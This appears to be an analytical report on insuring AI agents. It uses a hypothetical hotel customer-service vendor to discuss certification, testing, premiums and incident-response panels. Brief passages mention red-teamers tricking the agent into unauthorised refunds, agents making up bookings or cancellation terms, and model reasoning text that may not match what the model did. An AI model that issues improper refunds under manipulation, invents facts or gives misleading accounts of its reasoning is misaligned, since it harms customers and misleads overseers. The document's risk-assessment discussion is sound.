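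A liability insurer has a further reason to care about NIST's AI framework, even though nobody can be certified against it. When American courts decide whether a company took reasonable care to secure its computer systems, they have tended to look to NIST's cybersecurity framework, which is free and published by the government, and have rarely mentioned the equivalent ISO standard. Trout and colleagues expect the same to happen with AI. Following NIST's advice and keeping records of having done so could therefore help the hotel vendor more in a lawsuit than a certificate would.

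A certificate can be weak evidence because the applicant often decides what the auditor examines. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor chooses which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The hotel vendor might certify a version that only answers questions and then sell the one that issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

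AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, similarly argues that tests of an underlying model cannot establish that a particular deployment has proper controls. So the hotel vendor can't rely on its developer's certificates. The hotel chain can't rely entirely on the vendor's either, especially if the chain connects the agent to its own booking system.

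### AIUC's position

AIUC wrote its standard to sell insurance. When it launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, it planned to build the insurance, audits and certification together (Fortune, 2025). Outside auditors now check a vendor's safeguards, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews both and issues the certificate. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says auditors must look at an agent's production code, configuration and logs. BSI, the British standards company, also carries out AIUC-1 audits. At least one company in the hotel vendor's line of work has a certificate: Ada, which sells customer-service agents (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*).

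Zeltser sees a conflict of interest here. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, awards the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible, so it has a commercial reason to let vendors pass. He compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies they rated and inflated the ratings.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would suffer if certified agents caused losses. How much it would suffer depends on its contracts. Proeve reports that Beazley, a large insurer, issues AIUC's policies, so Beazley owes the claims. Suppose an agency in AIUC's position earns $70,000 a year in commission and testing fees from a doubtful vendor whose expected claims are $150,000 a year. If the agency has agreed to bear 10 percent of claims, it can expect to pay $15,000 a year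 and still come out $55,000 ahead. Turning the vendor away would make financial sense only if the agency bore more than about 47 percent of claims. If a vendor gets the certificate but buys its insurance elsewhere, the agency loses only some of its reputation when the vendor's AI agent fails.

Reputation may matter a lot to a young company, because the value of its certificate depends entirely on what buyers think of it. A firm that sees both test results and claims can also improve its standard faster than one that sees neither. Underwriters Laboratories, which American fire insurers founded in 1894, is a respectable precedent. To judge AIUC, it would help to know what share of claims it bears and whether any insurer other than Beazley gives weight to its certificate.

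AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance to the Financial Stability Board, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could become "a source of correlated false confidence". If one firm's tests miss a fault, every agent it has certified may share that fault, which is another case of the accumulation problem.

The conflict also affects what people read about the standards. Besides Trout, two of the people who wrote the four-way comparison above work for AIUC. They disclose this, judge all four standards by their published texts, and list AIUC-1's drawbacks. Zeltser describes ISO 42001 and NIST's framework much as they do. But the comparison gives prominence to test scores and frequent revision, which was always likely to favour AIUC-1.

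AIUC also has ties to Anthropic, a major developer. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has invested in AIUC, and AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Anthropic's competitors might reasonably want someone else to test agents built on their models.

### Testing the system

At a conference covered by The Royal Gazette, a Gallagher Re executive said insurers can either study lawsuits to see how often AI causes losses and how large they are, or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Testudo underwrites from litigation data, which Proeve considers thin, while Armilla and AIUC test applicants' systems.

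Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for roughly comparing systems. A performance evaluation imitates the agent's real work; testers might send the hotel agent 3,000 typical questions from guests and count the wrong answers. In red-teaming, testers might pretend to be a hotel manager who has authorised a refund. In chaos testing, engineers deliberately break something, such as the connection to the booking system, and see whether the agent reports that it can't find a booking or makes one up.

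Armilla tests models before it covers them. It also checks whether the client manages risk in line with international standards, as Newsmax reported. It has evaluated more than 500 AI systems, according to Proeve.

In one published AIUC case, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, says that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It then obtained a certificate and insurance for the agents its customers use.

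One cannot tell from the number of tests how many the agents failed, and even a perfect result would leave a fair amount of doubt. Spread evenly, 5,835 tests come to about 417 per category. If something never happens in *n* independent tries, one can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 417 tries, that limit is about 0.7 percent, or 7 failures per 1,000 similar attempts. To show that an agent falls for a certain kind of trick less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure, and the result would cover only the kinds of trick they had thought of.

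Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a performance warranty that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level or its output is discriminatory. The warranty works best for a system with a clear measure of success, such as one that flags fraudulent payments. Von Gablenz told Risk & Insurance that his team includes research scientists who look for reliable ways to measure the risks of models whose inner workings nobody can inspect, but he did not describe the tests.

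Trout and colleagues concede that testing is too slow and expensive for many customers because it takes skilled people. A $15,000 test might be worthwhile before an insurer takes on $10 million of risk from the hotel vendor, but it would make no sense for a bakery that pays $1,000 a year to insure its chatbot. Trout and colleagues hope that automation, including AI agents that help with the underwriting, will bring the cost down.

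A good test also needs access to the system, and both policyholders and insurers have reasons to hesitate. Proeve writes that policyholders fear insurers will use what they learn to dispute a claim. Insurers may not want to look either, because if they find a weakness in a client's system and do nothing about it, the client might later sue them. Proeve learned this at a cyber agency, where it was "better not to know". An insurer that plans to test its clients should agree with them beforehand on who must fix any weaknesses the testers find and whether the findings can count against a claim.

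### Do test results predict losses?

In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, which argued that current methods of evaluating AI "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Most published results come from benchmarks, which score a model's ability on fixed tasks. These help compare models under controlled conditions but miss much of what a model does in ambiguous situations, as Global Reinsurance explains in its account of the report. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) also reports the complaint that testers concentrate on measured performance and neglect behaviour in real use.

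Gallagher Re's Ed Pocock adds that benchmarks could worsen accumulation risk. If developers all chase the same scores, their models may become more alike and fail in the same ways, he says in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

The report takes its title from Anthropic's decision to release a powerful model, Mythos, only to selected organisations. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), Gallagher Re asked how insurers could price the risk of models that are closed to independent scrutiny. The question is serious for anyone insuring Anthropic, but it hardly affects the hotel vendor, which rents a model that its insurer could rent too. A restricted model may also have had some outside testing. In a summary of the report, Pocock cites an evaluation of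 Mythos by the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

Trout and colleagues, writing a month later, agree that benchmarks are a poor basis for pricing a particular deployment. But they argue that tests designed around one system can stand in for the loss data that insurers lack. Insurers can estimate how often the system will fail from a performance evaluation, and how bad a failure could get from red-teaming. These tests also have an advantage over loss records because they can distinguish between two agents built on the same model, and because they describe the current system, while past claims involve older models.

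This answers the complaint about benchmarks well, but it doesn't show that better tests predict claims. Proeve wants evidence that some measurable feature of an AI system goes along with more frequent losses, and that insurers can connect that feature to the size of those losses and to the risk across all their policies. He has found no public demonstration of this. He notes that a system's hallucination rate depends on who tests it, which questions they ask, which version of the model they test and what business it is used for. Many hallucinations also cause no financial loss. For example, a hotel guest who is told the wrong breakfast hours won't sue.

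The kind of evidence Proeve wants will take time to gather. Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 clients' agents and splits them into a better and a worse half. Over the next year, 10 clients in the better half make a claim, and 20 in the worse half. The difference would be very useful if it were real, but luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The insurer would need more clients or more years, and by then the agents and the tests would both have changed.

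Tests can still be worth paying for. If a red-teamer talks the hotel agent into a $5,000 refund, the vendor can fix the fault before the policy starts, even if no one knows how often guests would try the same thing. Tests are much less reliable for predicting how many claims will follow.

### The hotel vendor's evidence file

The vendor needs to convince an underwriter who has never seen its agent. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board describes a similar case, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund, and lists what a company could show: the settings that control which tools the agent can use, limits on transactions, records of what the agent did, any human approvals and the results of an outside test. The hotel vendor's file might look like this.

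| Item | What the vendor sends | What the underwriter should check |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Model version, instructions, data sources and tools | Whether the hotel chain will use the same set-up |
| Limits | Without approval, at most $500 per refund and 100 refunds a day | Whether the refund system enforces this even if the agent misbehaves |
| Human review | 1,200 larger refunds proposed last quarter, 84 rejected | A sample of the approvals |
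| Performance evaluation | 3,000 realistic questions about terms, 9 wrong answers | Who wrote the questions and marked the answers |
| Red-teaming | 6 improper refunds in 400 attempts; after a fix, none in 400 | Whether the second round included new tricks |
| Certificate | AIUC-1, covering the agent and its refund tool | The date of the latest quarterly test |
| Incidents | Two false promises to guests, and one that an employee caught in time | Whether the logs show others |
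| Responsible person | The chief engineer's name and powers | A conversation with the engineer |

The limits are probably the strongest item. If the refund system enforces them, an attacker who takes over the agent can steal at most $50,000 a day before a person has to approve anything. Even without knowing how likely such an attack is, the underwriter can see that losses would take months to reach $10 million. But the limits do nothing about false promises, which worry the hotel chain most.

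The underwriter has to rely on the performance evaluation to assess the risk of false promises. The agent answered nine of 3,000 questions wrong, or 0.3 percent. At that rate, if guests ask 200,000 questions about terms in a year, it will get about 600 wrong, though with a sample of this size the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 270 to 1,140. The test does not measure how many guests given wrong answers would lose money or complain. The vendor's incident records might give a rough idea, if they go back far enough.

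The logs should record what guests wrote, what the agent looked up, which refunds it issued and who approved them. Some models also write out their reasoning, which a vendor might submit to explain a mistake. AIUC advises against treating this text as reliable, because it may not match the steps the model took.

Finally, the vendor should list the changes that would make the file out of date, such as a new model version, another tool, a higher refund limit or a different kind of customer. It could offer to tell the insurer about them and to repeat the affected tests before guests use the changed agent.

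## Setting the premium, and whether it rewards safety

After an insurer agrees to cover the hotel vendor, it sets a premium, which may affect how careful the vendor is. The insurer starts with the claims it expects to pay. Suppose an underwriter estimates from the vendor's file a 4 percent chance per year of a claim above the $250,000 retention, with an average cost to the insurer of $3 million. The expected cost is 4% × $3 million, or $120,000 a year. The premium must also cover brokers, staff and a return for the investors whose capital backs the policy. If the insurer keeps 60 percent of each premium for claims, it will charge $120,000 ÷ 0.6, or $200,000.

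The 60 percent is only an example. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) uses the records of a large American car insurer whose average customer paid $380 for six months of liability cover. Liability claims came to $164 per customer, or 43 percent of the premium.

The 4 percent is much harder to justify, even with test results. The vendor's tests implied roughly 600 wrong answers about hotel terms each year, and a 4 percent yearly chance of a large claim means one every 25 years on average. If all large claims came from wrong answers, the underwriter would be assuming that one wrong answer in 15,000 leads to a large claim, and no test of the agent measures that rate. If the true rate is one in 7,500, the premium should be $400,000.

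### When a discount pays for a safeguard

Suppose the vendor could buy a system that checks every promise about money before the agent sends it. The system costs $50,000 a year and halves the chance of a large claim. An insurer that knew this would expect to pay $60,000 a year in claims and would charge $100,000.

The underwriter may have little evidence beyond the vendor's word that the safeguard works. An underwriter who sees a 40 percent chance that it works as described, and a 60 percent chance that it does nothing, will grant 40 percent of the full discount, or $40,000. The vendor also saves an average of $5,000 a year because it will pay its $250,000 retention half as often. The total saving of $45,000 is less than the safeguard costs, so the vendor doesn't buy it.

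| Share of the full discount granted | Premium | Vendor's total saving | Gain or loss after paying for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $5,000 | −$45,000 |
| 40% | $160,000 | $45,000 | −$5,000 |
| 45% | $155,000 | $50,000 | 0 |
| 70% | $130,000 | $75,000 | +$25,000 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $105,000 | +$55,000 |

The safeguard would prevent $65,000 of expected losses a year for $50,000, so the vendor and the insurer together would be better off with it. Better evidence could make it worth buying for the vendor. If a $15,000 test raised the underwriter's confidence to 70 percent, the vendor could pay for both the test and the safeguard and still come out $10,000 ahead.

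These figures assume that the insurer's expenses and profit shrink along with the expected claims, but they may not. In Jin and Vasserman's pricing rule for car insurance, the insurer adds its overheads and markup as a separate sum. If the hotel vendor's insurer did the same, $80,000 of the premium would not change, the full discount would be only $60,000, and the vendor would need 75 percent of it to break even.

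A weak discount can leave the agent more dangerous than no insurance would. Suppose every serious mistake costs $3.25 million. An uninsured vendor would lose its $3 million in assets each time, so halving the chance would save it $60,000 a year and it would buy the safeguard. With insurance and a 40 percent discount, it doesn't. (If the losses varied more in size, the uninsured vendor might not buy it either, because it ignores harm beyond its assets.)

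Some safeguards cost too much for any discount to cover. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) gives the example of a company that could save $10,000 on a cyber policy with a $100,000 limit by spending $100,000 on security, which it is unlikely to do. Some cyber insurers also lower the retention for clients who use their security services, but removing it entirely would be worth at most $10,000 a year to the hotel vendor.

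### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on premiums

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Many in government and industry hoped that premium discounts would spread good computer security, much as fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance never spread good security in this way, and that AI insurance will likewise fail to spread good safety practices.

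Schwarcz and Wolff begin with the shortage of loss records. For years American companies had to report breaches of personal data but few other cyber incidents. Insurers gradually built up claims files, but attackers changed their methods. Schwarcz and Wolff say many clients' premiums doubled or tripled after the surge in ransomware. AI losses are often hidden too, because a company hit by malicious software may never learn that an AI system wrote it. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could learn to price crashes of self-driving cars, which are public and may be frequent enough to study.

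Trout replies that every new risk starts without loss records, and that insurers already know what some AI failures would cost, such as a copyright lawsuit. Early nuclear insurers had very few accidents to study and still estimated the rate of serious ones to the right order of magnitude. But Trout agrees that the speed of change is a difficulty, since last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's models. AI insurers have an advantage over cyber insurers because many AI failures are accidents, with no attacker adapting to each new defence.

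Insurers also face the cost of examining each client. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI systems to be at least as hard to assess as ordinary computer systems. They cite an IBM study in which 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those had no access controls for their AI systems. That finding might actually help underwriters, who could ask clients about access controls, but it would be more useful if it were known how many of the other companies also lacked them.

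CSIS also thinks the main problem is that insurers lack information. It cites a Geneva Association assessment that judged generative AI by nine standard criteria of insurability and found that it failed three and was under strain on five. In CSIS's view, the most basic failure is that insurers don't know which models their clients run, or whether the safeguards those clients describe exist.

Even an insurer with full access might not know which safeguards deserve a discount. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, cyber insurers' claims files often don't record what protection the client had, partly because the lawyers who oversee investigations fear that a plaintiff will obtain this information. Insurers also respond to accumulation risk by selling only small amounts of cover, and companies may then disregard the largest risks.

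Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that AI insurers will set premiums by the customer's size and industry, as cyber insurers do. Such pricing can keep an insurer solvent, but under it the hotel vendor falls in the top row of the table, where a $50,000 safeguard saves the vendor $5,000.

AI insurance could grow large even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right about what premiums reward. Sharkey and Abraham predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about whether AI liability is insurable will prove exaggerated, and that AI cover will develop as cyber cover did. Schwarcz and Wolff could accept that prediction, since they think cyber insurance grew while doing little for security.

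### How cyber insurers set their prices

American insurers file many of their pricing rules with state regulators, so researchers can read them. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined more than 180 filings from 2007 to 2017. Many insurers used a flat rate, as Romanosky explained in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Others adjusted the price for revenue and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones considered a client's security. The filings show the written rules, but underwriters may have had some freedom to depart from them.

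Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen studied what clients paid, using data from one of the largest American brokers (his summary appears in Pain and Romanosky). Specialist firms scan companies from outside and give them security scores, which are imperfect but help predict incidents. Companies with worse scores or past incidents were more likely to buy cyber insurance between 2019 and 2022. Yet the scores had no meaningful effect on premiums. Applicants' own answers to a security survey predicted which of them obtained cover, but the scores did not. Insurers protected themselves mainly by capping cover, particularly for large companies.

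A cap limits the insurer's loss but may do little for safety. If the hotel vendor's insurer offered a $5 million limit instead of $10 million, the vendor would have somewhat more at stake, but it could still lose no more than its $3 million in assets. People harmed by a $20 million mistake would receive $5 million less.

Ning's results come from a single broker, and the comparison of applicants covers only 2021 and 2022. Insurers may also have had sensible reasons to ignore the scores. Smaller insurers often couldn't get them, and the scoring firms sometimes revised a score after an incident, which makes past scores look more accurate than they were. Ning also found that companies did not become riskier after buying cover, contrary to what moral hazard would predict.

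Consumer policies follow the same pattern. *Insurance vs Digital Harm* (Jain, Hrle and Woods) studied 50 American and British home and cyber policies and found no evidence of discounts for customers with antivirus software or multi-factor authentication. The median price of cyber cover was $99 a year, so a discount would have saved customers little.

There is more evidence that insurers improved security by making it a condition of cover, as they eventually did with multi-factor authentication. In a survey by the security company Sophos, 76 percent of companies said they had spent more on security to apply for cyber insurance. Sophos sells security products and has an interest in that answer, but the result is plausible because a company that needs insurance to keep a large customer will pay far more to qualify than to earn a discount. A firm requirement could therefore work for the hotel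 vendor even though a $40,000 discount does not.

### Charging for how much a company does

Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that crude premiums may still reduce harm. The argument relies on a distinction in the economics of accidents between activity level, such as how many miles someone drives, and care level, such as how cautiously they drive each mile. A premium that ignores a client's safeguards gives the client no reason to take more care, but if it rises with the client's size or use of AI, the client has a reason to do less of the risky activity. Trout argues that this could slow down companies that would otherwise rush AI into use.

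Suppose the hotel agent handles a million conversations a year and the insurer charges 20 cents for each, which again comes to $200,000. The vendor is considering letting the agent sell spa treatments, which would bring in 15 cents per conversation after other costs. The insurance charge would turn that into a 5-cent loss, so the vendor drops the plan. That may be a good result if spa conversations are as risky as the rest, but if they are nearly harmless, the insurer has discouraged a useful service. A careless competitor would pay the same 20 cents, so the charge doesn't shift business towards the safer agent.

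Insurers often base premiums on revenue, which is a rough measure of activity. If the vendor raised its prices, its revenue and premium would go up even if its agent did the same work as before. If the vendor let the agent approve refunds of $5,000 instead of $500, the risk would grow but revenue might not change. Trout and colleagues recommend charging by use, as some car insurers charge by the mile, and having the developers of the underlying models help measure that use. The premium would then rise if a client's use of AI tripled during the year.

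The size of the charge also matters. The hotel vendor's $200,000 is about 3 percent of its revenue, which might lead it to drop a marginal feature but probably not to reconsider its whole business.

### Pricing an agent by its actions

An insurer might get closer to pricing care by looking at an agent's trace, the record of what it did. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this, in which the unit of insurance is one customer's agent doing one task.

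A set of fixed rules scores each action in the trace. The score depends on how much the action could affect, how uncertain its result is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly one could attribute a loss to it. The rules then multiply all this by how hard the action is to undo, so an agent that only reads files gets a score of zero. Combined with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy, the scores yield an expected claim. The premium is

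P = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × CVaR₉₅

where θ is a markup and CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. λ is the charge for the capital needed to survive those cases. On the hotel vendor's policy, with a 4 percent chance of a $3 million payout, the average over the worst 5 percent of years is $2.4 million. A charge of 3 cents on the dollar would add $72,000 to the premium.

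Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks for four types of customer and compared a single flat price with prices based on traces. The flat price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. Under flat pricing, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial customers received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. When low-risk customers could leave, they did, and the flat price rose towards the cost of covering the riskiest customers.

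The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the rules that generated the simulated losses combined the trace with the customer's assets, and so did the trace-based price. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 sampled loss estimates unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm the dollar amounts. They had no insurance claims to check those amounts against.

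A separate check on 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents better shows how much the traces reveal. Given one failed run and one successful run, the score rated the failed run as riskier about 64 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A neural network trained on the same runs reached 68 percent. A failed run here means that the agent didn't complete its coding task, and many such failures would never lead to a claim.

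In the experiment, accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, because the agents behaved the same way whatever their owners paid. Those losses fell only when the trace was also used to decide when to stop an agent for review. On 1,000 real coding traces, this cut the average of the worst 5 percent of estimated losses by 72 percent, to about $3,100. It required reviewing 19 percent of tasks, compared with 51 percent for the same protection from a panel of AI reviewers.

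The method is meant for agents with a fixed job and limited permissions, such as the hotel agent. It would not suit a general-purpose assistant, because an insurer could learn too little about the assistant's next task from its past ones. Even for suitable agents, good estimates were not enough to keep the simulated insurer solvent. It also had to charge heavily for the worst cases, and fewer customers then bought cover.

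### Drivers who knew the insurer was watching

Nobody in that experiment could respond to a price, so it cannot show whether careful pricing makes people more careful. Jin and Vasserman have evidence on this from car insurance. They studied an insurer's monitoring programme, which NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* describes as the first major one of its kind in the United States. New customers could plug a device into their cars for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking, and beeped when they did something that would hurt their score. Drivers got a discount of roughly 5 percent for joining, and a good score lowered their premiums at every later renewal.

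Jin and Vasserman used data on more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016 to compare each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring. They used the change among unmonitored drivers to allow for general trends. Monitored drivers made 23 percent fewer claims while the device was in the car. The reduction was about 30 percent when adjusted to a full six months of monitoring. The two groups showed no such difference in later periods, when nobody was monitored.

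The scores also showed which drivers were safer to begin with. After monitoring ended, the best-scoring fifth had about 60 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth had about 40 percent more. AI insurers still lack a measure of behaviour that predicts later claims like this.

Only 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the programme, and Jin and Vasserman think the effect on the average driver would probably be smaller. They also cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from being watched. Claims went back up once the device was gone, even though the discount continued. An insurer that tests an AI agent only before the policy starts may get a similar result. For example, a vendor might assign three people to review refunds in the month of the test and only one afterwards.

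The average renewal discount was only about 7 percent, far less than the hotel vendor would need. It may have been enough because braking earlier takes a driver almost no effort. Discounts for AI safety will probably work best for similarly easy precautions, such as lowering a refund limit. Drivers also know how to drive more safely, whereas a vendor may not know how to stop its agent from inventing cancellation terms.

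### Losing the client to a cheaper insurer

Monitoring stayed rare partly because other car insurers offered cheap policies without it. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied could not push drivers into the programme by charging unmonitored drivers more, because those drivers would have switched to a competitor. AI insurers that ask for tests and safeguards also risk losing customers to insurers that don't.

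Suppose three insurers bid to insure the hotel vendor. A careful one tests the agent, requires the $50,000 safeguard and adds the $15,000 cost of the test to its premium. The other two skip the test and don't require the safeguard.

| | Careful insurer | Rival charging the full cost | Rival charging too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $115,000 | $200,000 | $155,000 |
| Safeguard | $50,000 | 0 | 0 |
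| Vendor's expected retained losses | $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Vendor's total yearly cost | $170,000 | $210,000 | $165,000 |

The careful insurer easily beats a rival that charges the full cost of the risk, and competition makes the agent safer. But it loses to the rival that charges too little, which should eventually go out of business but may take a while to notice its mistake. With ten clients like the vendor, that rival has a 29 percent chance of going three years without a large claim. After three such years, the careful insurer will look overpriced, and its managers may question why it requires the test.

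In a soft market, cover is plentiful and prices are falling. Trout and colleagues blame such a market for cyber insurers' leniency before the ransomware surge. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to be lenient too, because the market is growing quickly and each insurer wants a share.

Buyers add to the problem. Pain and Romanosky note that some companies buy cyber insurance only because a contract requires it. The hotel vendor is one of these, and will prefer the cheapest policy that satisfies the hotel chain. The chain has more reason to care about the agent's safety, because it or its guests would bear much of any loss beyond what the insurer and the vendor can pay. It could require an independent test of the agent as well as proof of insurance, and then an insurer would gain nothing by not requiring the test itself.

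A careful insurer also risks paying for information that its rivals then use. If it tests the hotel agent and finds it safe, another insurer could read the report and offer a lower price the following year. Jin and Vasserman modelled a rule that would make the insurer they studied share its driving data with competitors. They predicted that the insurer would offer smaller rewards for monitoring, fewer drivers would agree to be monitored and consumers would end up worse off. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to share incident records, and argue that secrecy is worth less in AI because the data goes out of date within months. Sharing these records need not discourage testing if each insurer can keep the results of tests it paid for private. If the vendor pays for the test, it can show the report to every insurer that bids.

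## How cyber insurers choose, pay and drop incident-response firms

Cyber insurers have done little to reward good security through their premiums, but they have much more control over what happens after an attack. Most cyber policies pay for incident response, which means finding out how the attackers got in, getting them out and restoring the systems. Outside firms usually do this work, and in one set of 70 cyber claims they accounted for most of the cost. The victim has little reason to haggle over the price because the insurer pays, and the insurer has trouble telling whether the work was any good.

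Woods and Böhme (2021), in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, found that insurers in the United States decide which firms get incident-response work, agree prices in advance and stop sending work to firms that disappoint them. They call this a private ordering, a set of rules that the parties to a trade enforce among themselves without going to court. Their study is the main evidence that insurers can govern a market for expert services. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to adopt much of this system for incidents involving AI agents.

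### The interviews and the workshop

Woods and Böhme collected the lists of approved response firms that 24 insurers had published. The lists had 480 entries but only 151 different firms, because many firms appeared on several lists. They also interviewed 29 people: 13 technical specialists, ten people from insurance, five lawyers and a recruiter. They used the lists and interviews to draw up 12 "stylised facts", which are statements that hold in most cases but leave out some details.

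They then presented the 12 statements in a live broadcast on Twitch and asked viewers to contradict them. Sixty-one people watched and 17 wrote in the chat. The viewers overturned one statement, that victims often replace their technical investigators partway through. They said this was rare, and that a firm would stop getting work if it happened more than twice.

The workshop was a fairly weak check. Viewers could use pseudonyms, so nobody knows how many were experts or how many had already given interviews. About a fifth watched from the researchers' own country, and Woods and Böhme assume these were colleagues.

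The published lists are firmer evidence, but they show only which firms are eligible for work. For example, the response firm SpearTip appeared on only one list but reported working on more than a thousand insurance claims. The study also did not measure the quality of the investigations.

The European Commission funded Woods's work on the 2021 study. Woods has since joined the cyber insurer Coalition, according to Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on the attorney-client privilege tactic shaping every IR investigation*.

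### One attack, from the phone call to the bill

Suppose the hotel vendor has a cyber policy as well, and criminals lock its servers and demand a ransom. The vendor calls the hotline listed in its policy. In the United States, a law firm usually answers, asks what has happened and recommends other firms from the insurer's panel, a list of firms whose fees the insurer has already agreed to pay.

To join the panel, a forensics firm, which investigates the attack, has to accept the insurer's terms, including an hourly rate or a fixed price for simple jobs. Joining can take a long time; one firm exchanged documents with an insurer for over a year and then gave up. In return for steady work, firms typically charge insurers about 30 percent less than the market rate. At that discount, a 150-hour investigation by a firm that normally charges $400 an hour would cost $42,000 instead of $60,000.

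The panel may include famous investigators, but the client will probably get a cheaper and less well-known firm. People in the trade have called this "bait-and-switch", though there are more innocent reasons for it: famous firms have limited staff and avoid routine cases. Clients can't bypass the insurer's hotline by phoning a panel firm directly, because panel firms have instructions to send them back to the insurer. *Economics of incident response panels in cyber insurance* (Arce, Woods and Bohme, 2024) models when a client would accept the hotline's recommendation, and shows that, in theory, a panel that mixes more and less efficient firms can also reduce adverse selection.

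Next, the law firm hires the investigators on the vendor's behalf, partly to make it harder for anyone who sues the vendor to obtain the investigators' findings. The lawyers and investigators have usually worked together before and have a standard contract ready, so they only need to settle details such as how many machines to examine. The insurer, or someone it has authorised, then approves the plan. Ransomware cases may involve more firms. One interviewee described a regular arrangement in which one firm investigated, another negotiated with the criminals and a third sent the payment.

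The lawyer follows the investigators' progress and updates the insurer, mostly orally. The insurer judges a firm by how it has done over many claims and rarely checks the details of a single job. It sends less work, or none, to firms that have done badly.

The vendor could have chosen its own investigators, but it needed to arrange this when it bought the policy. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that a client may then have to pay the difference if its preferred firm costs more, which in this example would be $18,000. If the vendor hires an unapproved firm on Friday night, the insurer may refuse to pay the bill. Claims staff told Woods and Böhme that most of their disputes started this way.

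### Hiring investigators while the servers are down

Without the panel, the vendor would have to look for investigators while its business was shut down. Its yearly revenue is $6 million, so a complete shutdown costs about $16,000 a day in lost sales. Three days of comparing offers would cost more than the $42,000 investigation. This creates what economists call a hold-up problem, in which a forensics firm that knows the vendor can't afford to restart its search can charge a high price or propose more work than the vendor needs.

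An insurer avoids most of the problem by doing one search for all its clients and negotiating before an incident happens. It also needs investigators regularly, so a firm that overcharges it risks losing future work from its other clients. Insurance Times quotes a policyholder, Barnsdale, whose company had to rebuild its systems from scratch and was back online within 72 hours. Barnsdale thought finding the same technical help alone would have taken weeks or months, largely because contracts take so long to agree.

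For the 2023 study, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz, the critics of AI insurance, joined Woods and Böhme, and the total number of interviews rose to 69. Woods and colleagues report that the summary shown to the Twitch audience had suggested that insurers were driving down quality. One viewer objected that it was a huge benefit to have firms that were used to working together, with rates and contracts already agreed. Working with familiar partners also saves time. Another viewer thought that for most claims good customer service mattered more than an elite technical team.

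Small companies benefit most from insurers' help in finding response firms. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, interviewed several large companies that already had response firms on call but thought insurance helped smaller companies find them. A director of a recovery firm said that victims are less likely to pay a ransom if they can delay the decision by even a few days. Insurers can give them that time by covering lost income and sending specialists who know the alternatives to paying.

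### Paying for quality the insurer can't see

Insurers know exactly what an investigation cost, but they know much less about how good it was. Most of what they learn comes from the lawyer in charge. These lawyers see a lot of investigations, and some have trained in information security. Lawyers told Woods and Böhme that they valued investigators who responded quickly, communicated well with clients and didn't turn down cases. But an investigator could do all of this and still miss a back door that the attackers left. One interviewee said that forensics firms share spreadsheets of how particular lawyers like findings presented.

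Woods and Böhme give an example in which a good investigation costs the forensics firm $500 an hour, a poor one costs it $250, and the insurer can't tell them apart. If the insurer pays $500, the firm breaks even on good work but makes $250 an hour on poor work, or $25,000 on a 100-hour job. Raising the price doesn't help, because poor work still costs the firm $250 an hour less. An insurer that expects poor work will therefore offer only $250 an hour, and at that price the firm would lose $25,000 by doing the 100-hour job well.

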